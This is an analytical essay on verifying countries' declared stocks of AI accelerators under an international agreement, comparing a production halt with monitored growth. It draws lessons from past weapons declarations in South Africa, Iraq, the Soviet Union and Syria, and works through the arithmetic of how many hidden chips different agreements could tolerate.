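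Complete surprise is hard to achieve, though. The United States announced its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026 and enforced it three days later. By 12 November, Chinese AI companies were already trying to reserve Nvidia capacity at data centers abroad because they thought a scandal at Nvidia might lead to tighter controls, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). A large cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in capacity, and smaller AI companies were considering similar steps.

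A sudden rule can also scatter existing chips. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips after a US rule took effect. Two people told the broadcaster CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. These sellers had lost their intended customers, whereas most owners would have customers waiting after a production halt. Either change could still lead to many hurried sales, so an agreement should restrict transfers from the day it is announced instead of waiting for the first declarations.

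Owners also need time to hide the chips they already have, and how much time they get depends more on the date of the declaration than on the date of the halt. If a war suddenly closed Taiwan's factories, nobody could hoard new chips in advance. But if states then took two years to negotiate an agreement, owners would have two years to hide chips they already knew were irreplaceable. With an agreed halt, months of public negotiation would warn buyers before production stopped, so they could hoard new chips.

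Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for submitting registers, which would give owners still more time. They also discuss staggering the deadlines by cluster size, which would suit inspectors with limited staff, but acknowledge that this might give states more opportunities to hide chips. An owner could split a large cluster into groups too small to require registration. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would need earlier records to prove it had happened.

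Governments can prepare for a halt without announcing one. Barnett recommends that they identify stockpiles of AI chips at home and abroad and strengthen enforcement of export controls. This work would be useful even without a halt, so it would reveal less about their plans than creating a new inspectorate would.

### If concealment starts late

The hoarding cases support Greenblatt's expectation that active concealment would start late, so most chips would have ordinary records. Chinese companies bought H20s through normal channels even when they expected a restriction, and their orders left clear records.

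Even late concealment can affect a large share of the stock, because so many chips are new. If capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, companies sold about 62% of the current stock during the past year and about 21% during the past three months. If China started diverting chips a year before a deal, as *AI 2040* assumes, inspectors would have reason to doubt the records for well over half of the stock, even though most chips from that year would still be at their recorded locations.

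Smugglers have already falsified buyers' identities to evade export controls, and Barnett notes that smuggled chips may lack the formal records investigators would use to trace them. Greenblatt's expectation is therefore more convincing for chips that American cloud companies bought than for chips that passed through middlemen in Southeast Asia.

Accurate records can also mislead inspectors. KrASIA reports that in Nvidia's fiscal year to January 2025, Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue by billing location but less than 2% by shipping destination. Nvidia said many customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices. Inspectors would need the shipping records to know which country to ask about the chips.

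A halt would preserve whatever mix of reliable and unreliable records existed on the day production stopped. If production continued and every new chip was tracked, chips from the year with doubtful records would become a smaller share of the stock, but inspectors would have just as many of them to trace.

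## What happened when states declared existing weapons stocks

No state has yet declared its accelerators, so predictions about who would hide them are partly guesswork. But states have declared weapons stocks, and inspectors have had to check whether the declarations were complete. South Africa, Iraq and Syria had stopped making the weapons in question, or said they had, so their histories give some idea of how much a halt in production helps inspectors.

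### South Africa: an account rebuilt from old records

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. It closed the plant that had made the uranium for them in February 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, which included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), the kind used in bombs. Because South Africa was no longer making HEU, this is the closest historical match to counting a stock of chips after production has halted.

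Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount of product with much more uranium-235 and a large amount of waste, known as tails, with less. Ignoring losses in the process, inspectors can check the product with a simple balance:

*uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the tails*

The result did not match the amount of highly enriched uranium (HEU) in storage. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) called this an "apparent discrepancy" and suggested that poor measurement might explain it. The plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully because it was valuable, but they never had a proper system for measuring the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment.

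Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, shows how much this mattered. The plant had produced about 370,000 kg of tails with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456%, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. That standard error equals 263 kg of uranium-235, which gives a 95% margin of 526 kg. Cochran estimates that the HEU in store contained about 662 kg of uranium-235, so the margin was about four fifths of the amount inspectors were trying to verify. South African officials said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of the margin. From their wording, Cochran infers that it was between 88 and 105 kg, enough for about two more bombs of the South African type.

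The inspectors needed better evidence than the balance, and they found it in the plant's daily operating records. The rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. They showed which parts of the plant had been working, what went in and came out, and, from 1980, how much electricity it used. Inspectors went through thousands of these records to calculate how much HEU the plant could have made. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that this amount was consistent with the declaration. The team had also reduced the discrepancy substantially, though the IAEA did not publish the figures.

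A second plant, which made fuel for power stations, had a discrepancy too. Its accounts had used inaccurate standard values for the tails from one period, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos in *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*. The operating records showed that much more uranium-235 had gone into the waste than the accounts showed, and samples confirmed it. Correcting the accounts removed most of the discrepancy. The plant was still in service at the time and did not close until March 1995, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed the state corporation that ran both plants. Inspectors therefore relied on operating records to settle the history of both plants, though only one had closed.

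Stumpf says that the IAEA spent 21 months comparing South Africa's records with its declared output before reaching a positive verdict in September 1993. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, estimates that checking the weapons programme took about 30 person-days in the country and checking the uranium took hundreds.

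South Africa left its nuclear weapons programme out of its 1991 declaration, and the IAEA did not mention any signs of one in its 1992 report, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The government destroyed most of the secret documents before announcing in March 1993 that the weapons had existed. Inspectors could still check the identification numbers on the remaining parts against the weapons' assembly logs, and the numbers matched. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used, because its managers thought of the uranium as ordinary metal.

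### Iraq: a gap that nobody could close

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and the new UN Special Commission inspected the rest. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. Kelley writes that inspectors soon found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material.

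In the summer of 1991 Iraq also secretly destroyed many weapons it had not declared, and kept few records of doing so. It admitted this in 1992. Inspectors then had to dig up wreckage and compare it with whatever documents they could find.

Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, and the UN Special Commission eventually accounted for 817 of them. The commission knew how many the Soviet Union had delivered, and many of the missile remains had serial numbers.

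The chemical bombs, which Iraq had filled itself, were much harder to account for. Iraq declared that it had used 19,500 of them between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document that inspectors found in 1998 recorded only 13,000. Hans Blix, who then led the inspections, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the difference of 6,500 bombs, with about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, had to be treated as unaccounted for. US Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the figure in February while making the case against Iraq, and the invasion began in March.

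Most of those weapons no longer existed. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that production had resumed. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had come across about 5,000 chemical munitions, many corroded and all made before 1991. These were leftovers rather than the active arsenal Powell had described. Twelve years after production ended, inspectors still couldn't tell whether Iraq was hiding a large stock or had just kept poor records.

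Lack of access does not explain this. Inspectors had the formal right to go anywhere and interview anyone, although Iraq often obstructed them and they were absent from late 1998 to 2002. Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections alone took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. Inspectors did eventually piece together the nuclear account, helped by thousands of pages of documents they seized in 1991 and many more that Iraq handed over in 1995, after the general who had led the weapons programme defected. By 2003 the IAEA could document thoroughly that no nuclear programme remained.

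The inspectors lost some evidence themselves. They thought they might have as little as 90 days, so they destroyed equipment before fully examining it and could no longer work out how Iraq's centrifuge designs had developed. Kelley's first lesson for future inspectors is to analyze evidence before destroying it.

### Tanks beyond the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in November 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The parties exchanged lists of their equipment and its locations when they signed. Inspectors from the other side then checked the lists at declared sites, starting with a 120-day baseline period in 1992.

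During the talks, the Soviet Union moved equipment east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. By most accounts it moved well over 50,000 pieces, including around 16,000 tanks. The Warsaw Pact's published figures for early 1989 listed about 41,000 Soviet tanks in Europe, while the Soviet declaration in November 1990 listed about 21,000. Withdrawals, scrapping and differences in definition make the comparison inexact, but the move east accounts for most of the difference.

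This broke no rule, because the treaty was not yet in force. The declaration could be correct and complete for the area it covered while leaving out a large part of the army. The Soviet Union also argued that some of its ground units should not count because it had assigned them to coastal defence and naval infantry. Western governments rejected this argument, and the dispute delayed ratification.

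The parties settled both problems in June 1991. The Soviet Union agreed to count the disputed units' equipment under the limits and promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. Russia, which inherited the promise, missed the deadline for some of those pieces. Verification worked well inside the treaty area. The parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces there by late 1995.

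A chip agreement limited to certain countries would have the same weakness. If it covered China and the United States but not Malaysia or the Gulf states, owners could ship chips there before signature without breaking it. Halting production would not prevent this, because the chips would already exist, as the Soviet equipment did before it was moved across the Urals. The agreement would need to cover every country with suitable data centers, or at least require members to declare the chips they had recently sent elsewhere.

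### Syria: thirteen years of amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The declared chemicals had all left the country by June 2014, and foreign facilities finished destroying them in January 2016.

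Checking whether Syria's declaration was complete went much worse. An OPCW team interviewed officials, took samples and compared the results with what Syria had declared. Syria amended its declaration at least 17 times, often after the team confronted it with new evidence. The team identified 26 issues and had resolved only seven when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Sarin killed dozens more people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, when all the declared sarin ingredients were supposedly gone.

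Syria's new government let inspectors search properly. In May 2026, an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions, related materials and extensive documentation, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The munitions included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. By September, Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

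Syria has also given the OPCW around 100,000 documents on the old programme, according to Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*. That figure comes from Syria's state news agency, which has reason to present the government as cooperative, but the OPCW has expressed confidence in the government too. Its members restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026), and its head praised Syria's cooperation in November (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). Inspectors still have to work out whether the weapons found so far are all that remain.

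### What decided the results

| Stock | Had production stopped? | Surviving records | Cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's HEU | Yes | About 15 years of operating records | Good | Main account settled in about two years, formal conclusion after 19 |
| Iraq's chemical weapons | Yes | Few for the weapons destroyed in secret | Poor for most of the period | Gap still open after 12 years |
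| Soviet equipment under the 1990 treaty | No | Detailed lists for the treaty area | Mixed | Lists checked in Europe, large stock left outside |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Officially | Largely withheld until 2024 | Poor until 2024, then good | Undeclared weapons found after almost 13 years |

Production had stopped in both South Africa and Iraq, but efforts to verify their declarations had opposite results. Four cases are too few to separate the causes, and cooperation may partly result from an earlier decision to disarm. South Africa had already decided to give up its weapons, so it had little to lose by opening its files. But Syria allows a comparison within one country. The hidden weapons were there both before and after the government changed in December 2024, and inspectors found them once the new government wanted them found.

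More time helped inspectors only when they had evidence to check. In South Africa, they used it to go through more records. In Syria, where the government did not cooperate, ten years of meetings resolved only seven issues.

Baker finds that the strongest widely used systems for verifying nuclear arms control have had no known major failures, while the older inspections, which focused on declared facilities, did. But known failures don't include anything a state successfully hid.

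### How chips compare

Inspectors can count chips, which is a great advantage over uranium. South Africa's discrepancy came from measuring a bulk material badly, whereas inspectors can check whether a server contains eight accelerators. The starting estimates for chips are also more accurate. Epoch AI's model came within about 7% of Nvidia's own figures for most of its recent sales, while the first uranium balance had a margin of about 80%.

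Declared stocks are also easier to check when the items have serial numbers and come from a small number of makers. Nvidia's chips resemble the Scuds in this respect, since a foreign manufacturer has its own record of each one. Huawei's newer chips are more like the bombs that Iraq filled itself, because there are few foreign records to check them against.

South Africa's experience also suggests which records to save. For chips, invoices and stock lists are like South Africa's accounts, which contained errors that only its operating records revealed. The equivalent operating records would be factory test logs, repair logs and data center power readings. Companies may delete these after a few years, as South Africa was entitled to do, so governments should start requiring companies to keep them now. The worst gaps will probably be in the records of whatever owners considered worthless. South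 Africa's tails contained about 1,700 kg of uranium-235, more than twice as much as its HEU did, but nobody had measured them well. Failed and scrapped chips could leave a similar gap.

The number of AI accelerators would make them harder to verify than South Africa's nuclear weapons. South Africa had six finished weapons and kept its highly enriched uranium in one location, whereas the world's tens of millions of accelerators are spread across thousands of owners. A government can order one weapons agency to open its archives, but a chip inspectorate would have to collect records from cloud companies, universities and resellers.

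Undeclared items are harder to interpret when they have civilian uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that while sarin has no civilian use, the same GPU cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An undeclared rack of GPUs might therefore belong to a hospital that misread the rules, whereas an undeclared sarin rocket is a violation whatever its owner says.

Chips also emit no radiation and leave no particles behind. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and find traces of material removed long ago, but in an emptied server hall only the cables and cooling pipes would show what it was for. This may be a smaller disadvantage than it seems, because records helped inspectors more than such sampling did in both South Africa and Iraq. Kelley writes that sampling played almost no role in South Africa and added little in Iraq, where contamination in the IAEA's own laboratory work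 led to false accusations.

Exported weapons may be a closer match to AI chips than uranium or sarin, since they are also individual items with a known maker and buyer. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe an American programme called Blue Lantern, which checks arms sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery, and report that it has uncovered violations of export law. They also note that a state could evade customs checks by making its own chips or using older ones. After a halt, every chip would be an older one, so customs records would show new movements across borders but not chips already in the country.

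The comparison with chips may be weakest on politics. South Africa volunteered, Iraq had lost a war, and Syria's files became available only when its government fell. The United States and China would negotiate as undefeated rivals, as NATO and the Soviet Union did. Those talks produced good inspections within the agreed area, but the Soviet Union had the time and freedom to move tens of thousands of weapons out of it first.

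## Judging whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable

Even the best of these inspections left some doubt. A chip inspectorate would also have to report that a certain number of accelerators might be missing, and the parties would have to decide whether to accept that. If production halted, factories would no longer add to the hidden chips, so an inspector's report would stay valid for longer. But the declared stock would also stop growing, so each hidden chip would remain a larger share of the world's computing power than if production continued.

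### The same hidden chips with and without a halt

If the world has 20 million H100e and owners leave 660,000 of them undeclared, 3.3% of the total is missing from the declarations. The 660,000 figure is Epoch AI's central estimate of the capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It only illustrates a plausible size, because some owners of smuggled chips might declare them and other owners might hide chips that weren't smuggled.

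In the next case, the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the faster of the two growth rates used for the world total. (The match between the two 3.3s is a coincidence.) The table shows tracked growth with perfect tracking and with a small leak.

| Case | Hidden at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base | 660,000 (3.3%) | 660,000 (3.3%) | 660,000 (3.3%) |
| Tracked growth, no new chips lost | 660,000 (3.3%) | 660,000 (1.0%) | 660,000 (0.3%) |
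| Tracked growth, 1% of new chips lost | 660,000 (3.3%) | 1.1 million (1.7%) | 2.6 million (1.2%) |
| Untracked growth, 3.3% of new chips lost | 660,000 (3.3%) | 2.2 million (3.3%) | 7.2 million (3.3%) |

At the more recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, perfect tracking would bring the hidden share down to 1.3% after one year and 0.5% after two.

The case where inspectors lose track of 1% of new chips is the hardest to judge, because the share of chips that are hidden falls by almost two thirds in two years while the number of hidden chips quadruples. The falling share would reassure a government that cares about its lead over cheaters, but the rising number would alarm one that wants to prevent any large secret training run.

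*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a co-author of the *AI 2040* scenario, acknowledges in a footnote that as more chips are built, inspectors have to account for a higher percentage of the stock to rule out the same amount of secret computing power. For a hidden group of 100,000 H100e, two years of 3.3-fold annual growth would raise the required percentage from 99.5% to 99.95%, while a halt would keep it at 99.5%.

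### Destroying chips after a miscount

Some people would close the factories and also destroy most existing chips. This would increase the hidden chips' share of the world's capacity, because the parties can only destroy chips they can find. In the example, owners have declared 19.34 million H100e. If the parties destroy 90% of that, 1.93 million H100e remain, and the hidden 660,000 H100e make up about 25% of the world's capacity.

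If *h* is the hidden share before the destruction and *d* is the fraction of declared chips that the parties destroy, the hidden share afterwards is:

*h ÷ (h + (1 − d)(1 − h))*

The table applies this to a hidden share of 3.3%. It also gives the largest hidden share the parties could accept beforehand if they wanted it to be no more than 5% afterwards.

| Declared chips destroyed | Hidden share afterwards, starting from 3.3% | Largest starting share that ends at 5% |
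|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 5% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 77% | 0.05% |

Greenblatt considered an accuracy of 5% good enough for a minimal agreement. But if 5% of chips were hidden and the parties destroyed 90% of the rest, the hidden chips would make up about a third of what was left. To keep the hidden share from growing, the count therefore has to become about ten times as accurate each time the parties cut the declared stock by a factor of ten.

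Destroying declared chips also widens the uncertainty about the hidden share. Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, or about 1.5% to 8% of a 20 million total. If all of them stayed hidden and the parties destroyed 90% of the declared chips, the hidden share of the remaining chips would be between 13% and 47%.

The balance between two countries could change even more. Based on the ownership shares for the end of 2025, five American companies held about 14.2 million H100e and Chinese owners held 1.1 million. If the Chinese government also controlled all 660,000 hidden H100e, the American companies would have eight times as much computing power as China before the destruction and less than twice as much after it. But many separate companies own the smuggled chips, so the government would first have to gather them.

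States could reduce this risk by destroying chips in stages. If 3.3% of all chips were hidden, states could destroy about 69% of the declared chips before the hidden ones made up 10% of those remaining. They could then pause until a further search had lowered the estimate of how many chips were missing. This would work only if production had stopped, because new chips would otherwise replace the destroyed ones.

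### How many chips it takes to break a limit

A training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's stock they represent. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. If a cluster achieves 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s running for a year can perform:

*100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 operations*

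These chips would take about seven hours to pass the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The draft's threshold of 16 H100s is based on a faster calculation speed, at which they would take less than three hours.

The same arithmetic shows how many H100s could break a given limit within a year.

| Limit on one training run | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Share of a stock of 20 million H100e |
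|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 80 | 0.0004% |
| 10^25 operations | 800 | 0.004% |
| 10^26 operations | 8,000 | 0.04% |
| 10^27 operations | 80,000 | 0.4% |
| 10^28 operations | 800,000 | 4% |

No count of the world's chips will be accurate to within 80 chips. An estimate that might be wrong by 5% could at best support a training limit of around 10^28 operations. Scher and colleagues supplement the count with whistleblower programs, interviews and restrictions on research. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model.

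However, a training run can break this limit without producing anything new. Scher and colleagues note that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Someone with 80 hidden H100s could violate the agreement and still produce a weaker model than those anyone can already download. To surpass existing models, the owner would need many more chips or much better methods.

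No fixed number of missing chips stays acceptable, mainly because training methods improve. The threefold yearly improvement used earlier is the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, which go up to 60-fold. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100e to train today, in two years it would take about 11,000 at the low rate and 28 at the high one. An inspectorate would have to decide how many missing chips to tolerate without knowing the actual rate.

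A halt might slow this progress, because researchers test many new methods in large experiments. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* says about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale or computing power, but gives no source. Even if that's right, a halt would leave researchers with all the chips they already had.

Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett writes that a frontier model can run on only a few GPUs. If the owner of a hidden cluster stole a dangerous model, inspectors would have to worry about clusters far too small to find with satellites or electricity data. Large hidden stocks would still matter most, because running thousands of copies at once takes many chips.

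### Plan A's argument for growth

*AI 2040* describes an American-Chinese agreement, called Plan A, under which chip factories keep running and most of the improvement in AI comes from adding chips. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes a scenario in which the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, establish where all the existing ones are, and require every chip to go to a data center that both sides can audit. Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but speaks only for himself in this post, says its authors expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips. According to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare.

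The plan tolerates some hidden chips because a secret project would have to compete with a much larger declared effort. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The secret project has about 1/200 as much computing power as the rest of the world uses for that research, and it falls behind.

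But 500,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in a year, 6,000 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A hidden fleet of that size would make their agreement fail completely, though it would be a minor problem under the other agreement.

The scenario's authors see some risk in secret projects. In a reply collected with *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of them says a secret project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading AI companies had before the deal. The team's model gives it about a 10% chance of developing AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal higher, at around 20%. That figure is one author's overall judgment, and it includes projects that are on track to overtake the deal and force the other side to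 respond. Both authors think the deal is more likely to collapse or seriously deteriorate than to be overtaken by a secret project.

These are careful guesses by the people who designed the plan, and they depend on when it starts. The claim that 98.5% of chips are traceable would be optimistic today, since smuggled chips alone may be 3.3% of the stock, or 660,000 H100e. That share would fall to 0.33% once the stock reached 200 million H100e, but a halt now would keep it from falling.

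The dilution can also make a secret project sound smaller than it is. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives a median estimate that China could divert 0.5% of the world's computing power. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, and an author replies that this is before accounting for detection. These figures imply a world total of about 300 million H100e. The hidden share would be less than a sixth of the 3.3% in the example above, but the number of hidden chips would be more than twice as large.

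### Whether better methods would help a secret project catch up

Plan A relies on chips for most of its progress because governments can guard them, whereas methods are easy to copy. It would also require companies to publish their training methods so that outsiders could judge whether new systems were safe, but anyone with hidden chips could read those methods too. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that a secret project could use about 38% of the declared world's progress under full publication, 24% if auditors released only selected findings, and 7% under the strictest secrecy.

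One critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that researchers will discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Similarly, a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* argues that the human brain may perform only about a petaflop (10^15 operations) a second. By the commenter's figures, a secret project with 1.5 million H100e could perform as many operations as millions of brains. A shortage of chips would hardly limit a project that used its hardware as efficiently as a brain does.

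In the discussion collected with *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, an author replies that sudden improvements of this kind have been rare, especially ones that work with far less computing power than the leading companies use. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests they are difficult. This is reasonable evidence about the next few years, but much weaker evidence about a freeze lasting several decades, which would leave far more time for a discovery to make hidden chips more useful.

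Another critic in that discussion thinks the declared chips are the greater danger, and that nobody could keep control of millions of AI systems as capable as top human experts. If so, building more declared chips to reduce the hidden share would add more risk than it removed. The scenario's reply is that declared AI research would be transparent and heavily regulated.

### When the agreement breaks down

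A larger declared stock of chips also makes a failed agreement more dangerous. Tom Davidson calls the extra stock "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In his reading of the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems, about five times faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

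Plan A proposes destroying most of the declared chips if the agreement breaks down. Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. If one side cheated, the other would have to give up its own data centers to punish the cheater, and might prefer to race instead.

If the governments did destroy the chips, a miscount would matter after all, because each country would fall back on its share of an agreed reserve in "cold storage". Davidson puts the shares at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. If the reserve held 10 million H100e (an invented figure), the United States would have 8 million and China 800,000. A hidden fleet of 500,000 would raise China's total to 1.3 million. Comparing that fleet with 200 million declared H100e would no longer mean much, so the count also has to be accurate enough for the situation after the agreement breaks down.

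Davidson leans towards starting with something close to a production halt, banning new chips and factories while AI advances slowly through better software. States could still add chips later if this proved to be the wrong choice, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. This seems a stronger argument for a halt than easier counting, because it holds even if inspectors could track every new chip perfectly.

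Davidson concedes that better software would probably leak to secret projects. That would be a particular problem under a halt, since each hidden chip would become more useful while the number of declared chips stayed the same. Tighter security would help, and developers could favor methods that work only on very large clusters. They could also design their software to run badly on the chips a secret project was likely to have. If these measures worked, an agreement could tolerate more missing chips even if the count became no more accurate.

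### A hidden fleet in a world without chip factories

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the governments in the scenario don't dismantle the chip industry by destroying a large part of the existing GPUs, the factories, and the machines that make the factories' equipment. The commenter thinks rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would then take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement would be much less frightening.

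One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden GPUs could matter more than under Plan A, where they would give their owner little advantage over other countries. If the world dismantled its chip industry in 2030, the hidden GPUs might still be running in 2040. By then, the project using them might have made its methods 10 or 100 times more efficient and be within a few years of automating AI research. The author didn't think it was obvious which plan would work out better.

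The commenter was less worried, partly because GPUs "probably mostly break after about 5 years of use". The failure rates used for the frozen base suggest that GPUs last longer. If 9% failed each year, 62% would still work after five years and 39% after ten, and if 1.7% failed each year, the figures would be 92% and 84%. Even at the higher rate, a fleet of 100,000 would have 39,000 working chips after ten years, and with tenfold better methods those could do as much as 390,000 chips can today. Nobody has good figures for chips that old, but wear alone probably wouldn't solve the problem.

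The commenter's other arguments are more persuasive. Governments that had destroyed their own chip factories would clearly be very afraid of AI, so they might not want a secret project. The commenter puts the chance that spies would discover one at over 70%, and expects that other countries would then bomb it. The owner of a secret superhuman AI would also have less to take over. In Plan A, the owner could try to seize part of an enormous stock of declared chips and an economy full of robots. After a long halt, the owner would have to build most of those chips and robots first, and others would probably notice.

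Another participant objected that each government, even one that feared AI, would still gain power by developing a stronger AI than the agreement allowed. The commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments when they could gain by cheating. The history of weapons declarations supports both views, since South Africa disarmed but Syria hid munitions for more than a decade.

A halt therefore gives hidden chips a larger share of the world's computing power, but it may also limit what their owner could do with any AI developed on them. How dangerous the chips are depends on whether an advanced AI could give its owner a decisive advantage without a large industrial base, which can't be determined by counting chips.

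### How accurate each agreement needs the count to be

Governments may also disagree about how many missing chips are too many. Friedman argues that a shared fear of AI wouldn't settle questions about relative power, such as who keeps the technological lead. Missing capacity of 500,000 H100e would be small relative to America's holdings but large relative to China's, so the two countries might judge the same inspection report very differently.

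An agreement should therefore state in advance what happens when a count falls short. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing power visible but gives no procedures for making decisions. Replying for Kokotajlo and colleagues, one of them says the group debated how much structure to impose and decided to let countries handle problems case by case. That leaves room for negotiation, but it could also turn every discrepancy into a diplomatic crisis. Countries could instead agree on a level of missing capacity that triggers extra inspections and a higher level that suspends any destruction of chips.

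The right levels depend on the agreement. Barnett points out that rules based on legal liability or on companies' safety reports can work with much less assurance than a ban on dangerous training needs. Under such rules, inspectors would mainly need to know who the large owners are, and a total accurate to within about 10% would probably be enough. The table lists this tolerance and those calculated above, all for a stock of 20 million H100e.

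| Type of agreement | Accuracy needed | How a production halt would affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, reporting or liability rules | Large owners known, total within about 10% | Helps slightly by keeping the list of owners up to date |
| Monitored growth, as in Plan A | Hidden share of about 1–1.5% | Stops the hidden share from shrinking |
| Limit of 10^27 operations on a training run | 0.4%, or 80,000 H100e | Helps, since two years of 3.3-fold growth would tighten this to 0.04% |
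| Limit of 10^24 operations on a training run | 0.0004%, or 80 H100e | Too little to make a count sufficient |
| Destruction of 90% of declared chips | 0.5%, to keep the hidden share below 5% afterwards | Necessary, since factories would otherwise replace the chips |
| Destruction of 99% of declared chips | 0.05%, for the same result | Necessary for the same reason, but the count would have to be ten times as accurate |
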